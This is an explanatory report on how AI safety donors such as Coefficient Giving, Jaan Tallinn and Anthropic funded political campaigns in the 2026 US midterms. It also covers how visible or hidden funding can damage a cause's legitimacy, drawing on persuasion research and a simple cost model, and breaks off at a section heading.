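# Political spending by AI safety donors: backlash and legitimacy costs

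## Who AI safety donors are and how they spend

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or people losing control of a system. Wealthy individuals and foundations have funded research on the problem for about a decade. Before the US congressional elections of November 2026, some people with the same worry, many of them employees of AI companies, also began spending heavily on political campaigns for stricter rules. A safety donor is any person, foundation or company that pays for advocacy or campaigns for stricter safeguards on advanced AI.

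One of the groups involved, Public First Action, puts transparency at the top of its list of AI policy issues and presses AI companies to reveal more about their systems. It also passes money to campaign committees. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Transformer calculated from official filings that at least $5.5 million of that money came from donors the group would not name. The arrangement was legal, and a researcher who had openly given $500,000 himself called it "pretty standard". But it made it easy for opponents to complain that a campaign for openness was hiding its backers. How much the complaint hurts the people who want AI rules is much harder to judge than whether it is fair. Some legislators may be put off, or hardly anyone outside a few newsletters may notice.

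### The donors

The largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its causes include AI, global health and farm animal welfare, and AI is growing fastest in dollars. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects over $1 billion for 2026.

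Its founders and many of its early employees sympathised with effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good with the resources available and from which many safety donors come. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the EA label now carries "a lot of baggage". He also rejected the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", which arose because executives of the AI company Anthropic favour it as a place to give. When early press reports connected Moskovitz with Public First, a representative told Gizmodo (*The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*) that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organisations were funding it. If that is still true, the biggest safety donor is not funding the biggest safety campaign. However, Transformer, the publication that criticised Public First Action's secrecy, discloses that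 Coefficient is its main donor.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, gives on a smaller scale. He funds grants recommended by a panel through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The panel had twelve members in 2025, and SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the expected total at $34.92 million. In a tally on the Effective Altruism Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of the money for the 89 recipients falls under AI.

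Anthropic differs from other AI safety donors because the rules it campaigns for would also bind Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded the company, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI. It has given Public First Action $40 million on condition that none of it is used to support or oppose candidates. The condition does not cover its staff's own donations. Chief executive Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a linked campaign committee, and several employees together added $2.15 million in a single quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

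Some individual donors do not work at AI companies. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's EA community, has given to both Democrats and Republicans. He told Axios he donates because crypto money scared candidates into line in 2024 and he does not want AI companies to do the same (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

### The groups that spend the money

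Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First Action in late 2025. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may do some political work without naming its donors. It has three affiliated super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democratic candidates, Defending Our Values for Republican candidates, and Public First for either. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts, but must disclose its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. When a super PAC receives money from a 501(c)(4), however, it only has to report the nonprofit's name, so the original donors can remain undisclosed. Political spending of this kind is known as dark money.

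Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026 as a $5 million super PAC for technology workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-October its super PAC and its own 501(c)(4) had together raised $11.7 million. Curi counts it as an AI safety group, but Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, places it in a separate camp of "AI populists", who care less about what advanced AI might do by itself than about who controls it. Gage also notes that two unions of teachers and academics help to fund it. Guardrails Alliance attacks candidates who take the AI industry's money, including some Democrats, while Public First mostly promotes candidates it likes.

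Both groups present themselves as opponents of Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants a single, light national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It too has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. The first major contest between the two networks was a New York congressional primary in June 2026, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's AI safety law, and Public First supported him.

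### What the money buys, and who can see it

Most AI safety money goes to grants that few voters notice. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, nearly five times the $72.3 million that Gage reports for AI-focused super PACs on both sides over the election. These grants fund research organisations, think tanks, fellowships and training programmes. One recent grant gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and another gave $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. Much of this is technical work with no political aim, and Coefficient's totals do not show how much of the money reaches people who advise governments.

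The grants can still have political effects, though. Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has trained. He presents this as a public service, but a critic could see it as a foundation supplying the government's staff.

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying federal officials. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (WUWM, 2026) cites figures from the reform group Issue One showing that Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times its spending a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent $1.02 million. Issue advertisements argue about a topic without asking anyone to vote for a candidate, and a 501(c)(4) can pay for them with anonymous donations. Public First Action's largest announced effort outside elections is a $15 million project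 to win over Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, July 2026).

Election spending is the best documented kind, because the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes it. It includes super PAC advertising and hard money, the legally capped and disclosed contributions that donors make directly to a candidate's campaign. The limit is $3,500 per person for each election, so a donor can give one candidate $7,000 across a primary and a general election. These sums are small beside super PAC spending, but they add up when colleagues give together. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, with Bores and the California state senator Scott Wiener as the top recipients. Candidates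 control how hard money is spent, and it attracts much less press.

Even when political spending is fully disclosed, voters may not learn who is paying for an ad or that the funder has a view on AI. One of the AI networks ran an ad in Utah telling viewers that President Trump had said Representative Celeste Maloy "will never let you down". The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes the text of such ads as generic enough for an AI to have written them. The committee names, such as Jobs and Democracy and American Mission, don't mention AI either. Leading the Future deliberately copied this approach from the crypto industry, which had learned to talk about whatever voters already cared about.

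### How much they spent in 2026

A syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit after the election puts Public First at more than $63 million and Leading the Future at $54 million or more. Other counts are lower, and the side with the higher total changes over the year.

| Count | Safety side | Industry side | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, June 2026, in WUWM | $16.6M | $23.5M | Super PAC spending by the Public First and Leading the Future networks |
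| Curi, 14 October | $48M | not given | Safety groups plus individual donors |
| FEC records to 6 November, in Gage | $44.4M | $27.9M | Independent expenditures; safety side includes Guardrails Alliance and similar PACs |
| NDTV Profit, after the election | over $63M | at least $54M | Public First's own number; Leading the Future's minimum |

The $63 million is the group's own figure, and it exceeds the independent expenditures (money spent for or against a candidate without the campaign's involvement) that all safety and populist super PACs together reported to the FEC. The rest presumably went to spending those reports leave out, such as staff, state races or issue advertising. Leading the Future's numbers show a similar gap, partly because it spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which is not a federal contest. Curi's $48 million figure dates from three weeks before the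 vote, but it also includes gifts from individual researchers, which a count of super PAC advertising misses.

Spending figures can differ even for a single race. Gage cites $3.2 million from FEC records and $4.8 million from press reports for Leading the Future's support of Darline Graham, the losing Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, while NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million.

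Groups also announce money they have raised but not yet spent. Public First Action said during the campaign that it had raised more than $80 million. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced more than $140 million in April, but NDTV Profit describes that figure as money committed, so the groups may not have received all of it. Transfers between committees can also lead to double counting. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the main super PAC ended June with $31.5 million after sending $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission. Adding up the outgoings of all three committees would count that $20 million twice.

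Some of the disagreement is about who is on which side. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI developers, including Anthropic, and a few individuals gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the election. Campaign-finance reformers who take this view see the fight over AI rules as a spending contest within one industry.

Public First launched as a counterweight to a richer opponent, Leading the Future, which had spent more as of June. By November the safety side had spent more, according to both federal records and the groups' own figures, though Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. This reversal is the important change for the argument about legitimacy. Neither network came near the $166 million of the crypto industry's super PAC Fairshake, or the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent.

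### Legitimacy, and three accusations

The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. An accusation can therefore damage legitimacy even if it is false, but only if people hear it.

A legitimacy cost is the support, access or credibility that a cause loses because people object to who pays for it or how, apart from the money itself. For example, a senator might stop meeting AI safety researchers because their funding embarrasses him, and the cost would fall on researchers who may have had nothing to do with any campaign. If Public First spent $1 million on a candidate who lost because voters preferred her opponent's tax plan, the money would be wasted, but there would be no legitimacy cost. Leading the Future has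 already incurred a legitimacy cost. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, in part because OpenAI employees revolted against it.

Critics often accuse AI safety donors of dominating policy, profiting from it, and faking public support, all at once. Any one of these accusations could be true while the other two are false. For example, a couple with a foundation could dominate a field of policy without profiting from it or faking letters from citizens, and a company could profit from a rule that most voters wanted anyway.

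**Astroturfing** means making paid advocacy look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. Proving it requires evidence that someone secretly paid for or scripted particular letters, rallies or spokespeople. Polls can't settle the question, because a cause with real public support can still have a fake crowd at a hearing. A Pew survey found that 58% of US adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, but this doesn't rule out astroturfing. Anonymous donations don't prove it either, since a super PAC with a bland name can hide its funders without posing as a neighbourhood group. Guardrails Alliance is more exposed to the charge than Public First because it presents itself as a movement of tech workers. Checking the charge would mean finding out how much of its $11.7 million came from workers.

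**Billionaire capture** is the charge that a few rich people set public policy through the people and groups they fund. Proving it requires showing that the money is concentrated and that officials adopted positions they would not otherwise have held. Donor lists can show whether the money is concentrated, which is plain in Coefficient's case and partly hidden in Public First's. Influence on officials is much harder to show, because donors also seek out politicians who already agree with them. Reformers differ on how much it matters which side the money supports. The Campaign Legal Center objects to all unlimited spending. In The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Colin McGlynn of the advocacy group Demand Progress Action said he would rather none of these PACs existed, but that while they do, he prefers to have some money on the side of regulation.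 Public First's spokesman also accuses its rival of billionaire capture, warning against letting "a few billionaires" decide the future of AI.

**The self-interest charge**, often called regulatory capture, holds that donors back AI rules because they would profit from them. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Financial interests are easier to observe than motives. For Anthropic, the checks are whether a given rule would cost it less than its competitors, and whether it keeps supporting rules that would cost it more. For a foundation or a private donor, the equivalent check is whether they own shares in an AI company that would gain. Critics usually claim both that a donor has a financial interest and that this interest explains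 the donation, but evidence of a gain would show only the first.

The effect of all three accusations depends on salience, the attention that the public and the press give an issue at a given time. High salience leads reporters to examine the donor lists, but it also leads more voters to want the rules the donors are spending money to promote. In mid-July 2026, Axios judged that candidates were not yet clearly winning or losing on AI alone. In November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to the NBC exit poll that Gage cites.

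## How visible money can weaken the cause it pays for

A donor list can damage a cause only if people respond differently once they know who paid. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have described several ways this could happen. Most of them had magazine articles, advertising or corporate lobbying in mind, so their ideas need some adjustment to apply to AI safety donors.

### Discounting a message because of its source

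*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) describes an experiment at Yale in which students read identical articles under different bylines. One of the four topics was whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students read that the article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy in an earlier survey, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

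The researchers counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which one moved away. The net shift was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Both groups scored almost the same on a quiz about the facts, so the students had understood the distrusted articles but were less willing to accept their conclusions.

The effect was 71% smaller when readers distrusted the source (6.6 against 23.0), but that figure is better treated as an upper limit on what distrust removed. No group read the articles without a source, so some of the gap may exist because a trusted name made an article more persuasive. The main analysis also covered only 61 students, who read the articles in a classroom and couldn't ignore them as they might ignore an ad. The pattern did not hold for every topic either. On the future of cinemas, a distrusted gossip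 columnist persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did.

The people named in this experiment were authors, whereas safety donors mostly pay other people to speak. Someone who hears that Moskovitz funds a think tank has to guess how much his money influenced what its researchers wrote. People might therefore discount a message less because of its funder than because of its author, or more if the funder seems to have wanted to stay hidden.

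Four weeks later, agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, leaving net shifts of about 12% for the trusted sources and 14% for the distrusted ones. This rise is called the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with the source when asked their opinion. If that holds for political advertising, a September story about who funded an ad might do little harm by November.

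But they expected an exception when a source and a position are so closely linked that thinking about the issue brings the source to mind. AI safety may be one for congressional staff who associate it with effective altruism or Anthropic. Most voters probably don't make that connection, at least until an opponent repeats it often enough.

### Noticing an attempt to persuade

People may also resist a message because they notice someone is trying to persuade them, even if they have nothing against the source. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about marketers' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with them. Recognising a tactic can change what an action means to people, as when a customer comes to see a shop assistant's compliment as part of a sale.

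Visible political money could affect how people see even a messenger everyone respects. Suppose a computer science professor tells a local newspaper that she supports an AI bill, and readers later learn that a campaign arranged the interview. They may still think she is honest and competent, but they now see her remarks as part of a plan.

The generic ads that both AI networks run are especially vulnerable to this. So were the crypto industry's ads against Representative Katie Porter, which accused her of mistreating her staff, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Viewers who know nothing about the funder see no tactic in such an ad, but once they learn that an AI or crypto group paid for a message on another subject, the mismatch looks like one.

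But noticing a persuasion attempt doesn't always make people more sceptical. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion tactics could lead consumers to judge a persuader and the product more favourably if the tactic used was credible. An ad that openly said AI engineers had paid for it because their own work worried them might benefit when viewers ask why they paid. Anthropic's support for AI rules could look honest to some people and calculated to others.

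### Changing what the fight is about

Opponents can also use a donor's money to start a different argument. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a political fight depends heavily on who joins it. *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) gives the example of a conflict between Tom and Dick, which changes as soon as Harry gets involved, whatever Harry does. Schattschneider developed the idea in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of unsigned student notes that quotes the book, he thought it "extremely unlikely that both sides will be reinforced equally" as a conflict grows. The side that expects to lose therefore has a reason to draw in bystanders who would support it.

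This is awkward for opponents of AI rules, because the Pew survey suggests that most bystanders want regulation. A bigger public fight over whether to restrain AI companies would probably win the donors more supporters.

Opponents would do better to change the question. Schattschneider called this the displacement of conflicts and considered it a prime instrument of strategy. He thought frontal attacks endangered a cause less than bigger or irrelevant conflicts that drew public attention away from it. Many voters side with safety donors on whether the government should restrain AI companies, but very few may side with them if the question becomes whether billionaires should write the laws.

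The safety side can change the question too. Soon after Public First launched, the Substack writer danieleth noted in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that Alex Bores was already campaigning on Leading the Future's opposition to him. When both sides accuse each other of being bought, the accusations may partly cancel out. But legislators could also decide the whole subject is tainted and do nothing. In a state legislature, that would suit the companies that want no new state laws. It's less clear who would gain in Congress, since Leading the Future wants a federal law.

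Schattschneider presented these ideas in a speech, without data, and said that such a point of view cannot be proved. His argument helps predict who will attack a donor's funding and when, but not how many people the attack will convince.

### Getting caught with a hidden sponsor

Hidden funding creates a further risk. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) uses a mathematical model to work out when a company gains from secretly paying a citizens' group to lobby. One of its real examples is People for the West!, which called itself a grassroots campaign in support of western communities. Corporate sponsors, including mining companies that wanted to keep cheap access to public land, supplied 96% of the group's money in 1992.

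In the model, an official has to decide how strict a rule should be without knowing how much harm a project would do. A local group knows, but the official can't simply take its word because the group always wants a somewhat stricter or laxer rule than the official does. Lobbying is expensive, so the group lobbies only when the outcome matters a lot to it, and the official can learn something from whether it does. The official learns nothing from the company's own lobbying, because the company wants a lax rule however harmful the project is.

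Suppose the harm is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the official wants the strictness of the rule to match the harm. A group that prefers lax rules lobbies only when the harm is 0, so an official who trusts the group sets a rule of 0 when it lobbies. Now suppose the company secretly pays the group to lobby when the harm is 10 as well. An official who suspects this learns nothing from the group's lobbying and sets a rule of 5, halfway between the two possibilities. The company still benefits when the harm is 10, because the rule would otherwise have been 10.

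The official can investigate some of the lobbyists. If an investigation finds a secret payment, the official concludes that the harm must be 10, because the group would have come without payment if the harm were 0. The official then imposes the strictest rule on the company. This backlash doesn't require anger, because the official learns from the payment what the company wanted to hide.

The model can also be used to work out how many lobbyists an official must investigate to deter secret payments. Let G be the company's gain from a lax rule, S the payment the group demands, and α the share of lobbyists investigated. When the official would otherwise trust the group, a secret payment is worthwhile to the company only if (1 − α)G is greater than S, so deterrence requires α to be at least 1 − S/G. If G is $10 million and S is $2 million, the official has to investigate 80% of lobbyists. Groups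 that demand little are the hardest to police, because a small S makes the payment worthwhile even when discovery is likely.

For a safety donor the roles would be reversed. The donor would secretly pay a group that worries about AI to demand strict rules, even when the group thinks the danger is too small to justify the effort. But a safety donor may not resemble the company. A donor who would stop pushing for strict rules if AI turned out to be safe is more like the local group, whose lobbying carries information. Accusing a donor of self-interest amounts to saying that the donor would want the same rules whatever the danger. That accusation would be easier to judge if there were cases in which the evidence of danger weakened and donors had to choose whether to relax their demands.

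Lyon and Maxwell prove that the official would be better off if companies had to disclose their secret payments. But they don't think disclosure would solve the whole problem, because a company can openly pay a group to lobby in every case, or never to lobby. In this arrangement, which they call a "bear hug", the official knows about the payment but can't tell what the group would have done without it. Legislators have a milder version of the same doubt about an AI safety think tank that fully discloses a grant.

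### Damage to unpaid allies

This suspicion can also harm people who never took any money. In the example above, the group that sincerely turns up when the harm is 0 used to get a rule of 0. Once the official suspects secret payments, it gets a rule of 5, so the same spending on lobbying achieves half as much. In a hearing with many groups, an official who can't tell which ones were paid would presumably give less weight to all of them.

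In the survey experiments in *Poisoning the Well*, participants trusted advocacy groups in general less after learning that a local advocacy organisation was a front for a corporation or a think tank. Lock and Seele, who also used a fictional scenario, found that people trusted an astroturfing organisation even less if they thought the practice was common. Each newly exposed front group may therefore make people readier to believe that the next organisation is one too.

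AI safety has already had a similar problem, in the judgement of the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten. People connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led the movement's first attempts to build political influence in the early 2020s. When FTX collapsed in 2022, he writes, it "poisoned the well for future efforts", including efforts by people who had nothing to do with the company. He also blames the movement's weak politics on a habit of keeping quiet, which formed because early warnings about powerful AI had inspired some people to found AI companies. It is hard to tell how much of the weakness came from FTX.

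Suppose a teacher writes to her state senator in support of a bill on chatbots. If the senator's staff think that half of their letters about AI come from an organised campaign, they may give hers half the weight. She can't easily prove that nobody asked her to write, and she had no say in the decision that made them suspicious.

### A simple model of cost and benefit

A small calculation can show how these effects combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are made-up examples rather than estimates.

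Suppose a campaign reaches R people and would persuade a share p of them if nobody knew who paid for it. A share q of the people reached learn who paid, which reduces their chance of being persuaded by a fraction d. With d = 0.3, a message that would have persuaded ten of them persuades seven. The campaign persuades pR(1 − q) people who don't know who paid and pRq(1 − d) who do, for a total of pR(1 − qd).

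Unpaid allies would persuade another k people by themselves. If the same share of their audience learns about the funding and applies the same discount to the allies, the cause loses kqd of those people. The net value of the spending, V, is therefore

**V = pR(1 − qd) − kqd**

The legitimacy cost is the amount the discount takes away, qd(pR + k). Part of it falls on the campaign and the rest on the allies.

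Let R be 100 thousand and d be 0.3. In a quiet period, the campaign could persuade 2% of the people it reaches (p = 0.02), and one person in ten learns who paid (q = 0.1). Measured in thousands of people, V = 1.94 − 0.03k. In a crisis, people worry more about AI, so p rises to 0.03, and reporters look harder at the donors, so q rises to 0.5. V is then 2.55 − 0.15k.

| People whom unpaid allies would persuade (k) | Legitimacy cost, quiet period | Legitimacy cost, crisis | Net value, quiet period | Net value, crisis |
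|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 1.94 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.20 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.95 | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 3.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 |

*All figures are in thousands of people.*

In every row, the legitimacy cost is more than five times as high in the crisis as in the quiet period. But the campaign also persuades more people in the crisis, so the spending helps the cause more then as long as k is below about 5.1 thousand. Above that point it helps less than in the quiet period, and above 17 thousand the cause would do better if the donor spent nothing during the crisis.

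Growing damage to legitimacy therefore doesn't prove that spending has become a mistake. A fivefold rise in hostile headlines during a crisis is some evidence of that damage, but it doesn't show how many more people were ready to listen.

The model may also explain some disagreements within the AI safety movement. A donor who looks only at the campaign's own results sees its value rise from 1.94 to 2.55, while an unpaid advocate sees the loss on her own work grow from 3% to 15%. Both observations are correct, but the donor has no direct reason to count her loss.

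The result depends heavily on p and the discount d. If a crisis exposes the donors without making anyone easier to persuade, p stays at 0.02 and the spending loses value however small k is. Even with no allies to harm, p has to rise to about 0.023 for the spending to keep its value. If p does rise in the crisis, the spending is worth less only when k exceeds a threshold, which is about 22,000 with d = 0.1 and about 900 with d = 0.6.

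### Where the assumptions may fail

**Opponents may attack anyway.** David Sacks's charge against Anthropic was about its warnings, which a company can give without funding ads. By Schattschneider's argument, a losing side also has reason to attack its opponents' funding, whatever the amount. The model, however, attributes all the suspicion that falls on allies to the donor's spending.

Suppose that in a crisis 30% of people would hear these accusations even if the donor spent nothing, and that the spending raises this to 50%. The donor is then responsible only for the harm to allies from the extra 20 percentage points, and V in the crisis becomes 2.55 − 0.06k. If nobody would hear the accusations in the quiet period without the spending, the threshold for k rises from about 5,000 to about 20,000. Critics who attribute every attack on a safety donor to political spending will overstate the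 harm the spending does.

However, spending can itself attract attention. danieleth expected two large super PACs on opposite sides of one issue to make AI more prominent, which he thought would help the side that voters agreed with. In the model's terms, more spending would raise both p and q. He also argued that political money has declining marginal value, because the first ads make a candidate known and later ones repeat the point. If p falls with each extra dollar while q keeps rising, a small campaign could be worthwhile and a very large one harmful.

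**Different people may apply different discounts.** Some Democrats may mind money from Anthropic less than Republicans do, and the reverse may hold for other donors. Averages can hide these differences. Suppose half the audience sympathises with the donor and applies no discount, and only 20% of that half hear about the funding. The other half applies a discount of 0.6, and 80% of them hear about it because the media they follow keep mentioning it. The average discount is still 0.3 and the average q is still 0.5, but the average of qd rises from 0.15 to 0.24. If the quiet period stays the same, the threshold for k falls to about 1.6 thousand.

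Hovland and Weiss found limited evidence that people discount a distrusted source even when they already agree with the message. They asked students whether an article's conclusion was justified by the facts. Among students who already agreed with the article, 72% said yes when the source was trusted and 51% when it was not. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 50% and 37%. The proportional drop was about the same in both groups. These opinions were about submarines and steel, however, and party loyalty in the 2020s may work differently.

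When visible funding makes people trust a cause less, who loses trust matters as much as how much trust falls on average. If an AI bill needs a few Republican votes, losing credibility with Republican legislators could defeat it even while national support grows. Public First Action's project to win over conservatives spends money on the group where this risk is greatest.

**An accident or scandal can bring in unpaid allies**, such as parents, churches and trade unions that had never spoken about AI. This increases k, so visible money can harm more of them. If k rises from 3 thousand in the quiet period to 10 thousand in the crisis, V falls from 1.85 to 1.05.

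But people may be less likely to mistake newcomers with their own reputations for paid campaigners. If the audience discounts the 7 thousand that the newcomers add by 0.1, while still discounting the campaign and the older allies by 0.3, V in the crisis is 1.75, so the spending is worth only slightly less than in the quiet period. The unpaid newcomers could also reduce what the donor's ads achieve. If they and the event have already convinced most of the people who could be convinced, p for a paid campaign may fall just as reporters start reading its filings.

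**Politicians may matter more than voters as an audience.** The model counts the people a message persuades, which suits an issue ad about AI. But danieleth describes the industry's election ads as an attempt to change politicians' incentives, whatever voters think about AI. Politicians and their staff usually know which group paid, so q is close to 1 for them in quiet periods and crises alike. A crisis instead raises the risk that voters will find out too. A candidate who welcomed a super PAC's help before a crisis might find it embarrassing afterward.

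### Which quantities researchers can measure

Published spending figures and advertising data give a rough idea of R. Surveys could measure q directly by asking people who had seen an ad whether they knew who paid for it. Counts of press coverage are a poor substitute because many voters never read it. Polls before and after a crisis can show whether people have become more worried about AI, but they give only weak evidence about p because they can't separate the effect of paid messages from that of the event.

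The hardest quantity to estimate is k. Studies such as *Poisoning the Well* show that trust in other groups can fall, which indicates the direction of the harm. Converting lost trust into a number of people would require knowing how many people the unpaid allies would otherwise have persuaded, and nobody records that. Election results don't provide this number either, because they combine the effects of the donors' money, the quality of the candidates and everything else that moved voters.

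The discount d is the easiest to estimate. Researchers can show the same message to randomly chosen groups, change only the name of the funder, and compare how many people each version persuades.

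## Experiments and polls on who pays for a message

After the US Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling let companies and unions spend without limit on elections, outside groups with unfamiliar names ran more of the attack ads that candidates used to run themselves. Political scientists ran experiments to test whether viewers reacted differently when an ad came from one of these groups. The best-known studies predate the AI super PACs, so they are evidence about how people treat hidden and exposed money in general, and applying them to safety donors takes some guesswork.

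### Ads from unknown groups

An attack ad can hurt its target, but it can also annoy viewers and hurt the candidate who paid for it. Suppose an ad lowers its target's support by 5 points and its sponsor's by 2, for a net gain of 3. If an outside group pays instead, and nobody blames the candidate who benefits, the net gain is 5 points.

Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov tested attack ads on a large, geographically representative sample of US adults. Washington Monthly's *Are attack ads by independent groups more effective* (2012) quotes their conclusion that ads from unknown independent groups were more effective "on net" than ads from candidates. The article also notes that people saw the ads inside a survey and that the race was fictitious.

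Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in *Attacks without Consequence?*, randomly assigning people to watch versions of a negative ad that differed only in sponsor. Candidates could benefit when a party, and especially an outside group, attacked on their behalf. According to Pacific Standard's *Five Studies*, participants had the least favourable impression of the candidate when they thought the candidate had paid for the ad, and the most favourable when they thought an outside group had. The most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that many voters don't connect candidates with the ads that groups run for them.

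This advantage comes from escaping blame for an attack, so it probably matters less to Public First, which mostly promotes candidates it likes. Positive ads give viewers little to resent. The result fits Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores better, though Bores could reduce the advantage by repeatedly telling voters who was attacking him.

A group's name can also make its message more credible. *Reading the Fine Print*, an article on issue ads, describes how campaigns adopt names that suggest ordinary people organising, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes". It cites an experiment by Weber, Dunaway and Johnson (2012) and later work as evidence that unknown groups tend to be persuasive. Weber and his co-authors also found that the quality of the ad didn't change the effect of its source.

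Well-known groups can be effective sponsors too. In an older experiment, some people watched a real ad by the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and others watched a version edited to name Al Gore as the sponsor. Viewers found the Sierra Club's version more credible and persuasive, and they remembered more of it. Outside groups may therefore have an advantage partly because politicians make poor messengers. A safety group that voters already knew and liked could sign its own ads and still do better than a candidate, but it would have to become known first.

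### When viewers learn who the donors are

Dowling and Wichowsky had studied disclosure two years earlier, in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013). They showed people an attack ad from an "unknown" group and varied the amount and format of information about the interests behind it. Participants who saw information about the donors were more supportive of the attacked candidate, according to the abstract reproduced on Election Law Blog. The researchers suggest that voters may discount a group's ad when they know more about the financial interests behind it. This discount is d in the previous section's model, and the experiment supports the assumption that d is greater than zero.

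Keeping donors secret may damage a political attack ad more than disclosing them, according to the headline of Raw Story's article on the same study, *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). This seems to contradict the finding that unknown groups persuade people well, but both could be true if anonymity helps a group only until somebody points it out. *Examining the effect of disclaimer options on the effectiveness of group advertising*, a later paper on donor disclaimers, also cites earlier research suggesting that an ad can suffer when voters hear that the group behind it doesn't disclose its donors.

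The $5.5 million that Public First Action received from unnamed donors is therefore a bigger liability than it looks in a filing. Even without knowing who gave the money, an opponent can tell voters that the group won't say. The industry side has the same weakness. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes Build American AI, a nonprofit arm of Leading the Future that can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

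Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) showed participants a fictional campaign ad and varied whether a candidate or a group had sponsored it, whether the group's money came from small or large donors, and whether participants learned about the donors from news reports or from a disclaimer in the ad. Before disclosure, ads from unknown groups did better than ads from candidates. When participants learned about the donors, the group's advantage disappeared, "leveling the playing field" in the study's words, quoted in Reuters' *A neat trick that makes political ads more effective*.

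This result has a simple form in the model's terms. Let g be the effect of an ad from an unknown group and c the effect of the same ad from a candidate. If disclosure reduces g to c, then

**d = 1 − c/g**

If the group's ad persuades ten viewers in a hundred and the candidate's persuades seven, d is 0.3. After disclosure, the group still persuades as many people as an ordinary campaign would. Disclosure removed the advantage it had gained from being unknown but did not turn viewers against the message. A safety donor who expects exposure might reasonably plan on the results of a normal campaign ad.

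Ridout and his colleagues also found that disclosure gave groups with small donors no advantage over groups with large donors. This counts against the billionaire capture charge, at least as an explanation of how ordinary viewers respond to ads, because people who disliked concentrated wealth as such should have discounted the large-donor group more. It also gives safety groups little reason to hope that voters will forgive their spending because workers or small donors paid for it.

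But viewers may react differently to a large donor in a fictional campaign than to a real one. Someone with no opinion about rich donors in general may have a strong one about Dustin Moskovitz or Dario Amodei. Voters might also care about the size of the donations only after an opponent has repeated it for several weeks, which is hard to reproduce in a single session.

### How little the usual disclosure tells people

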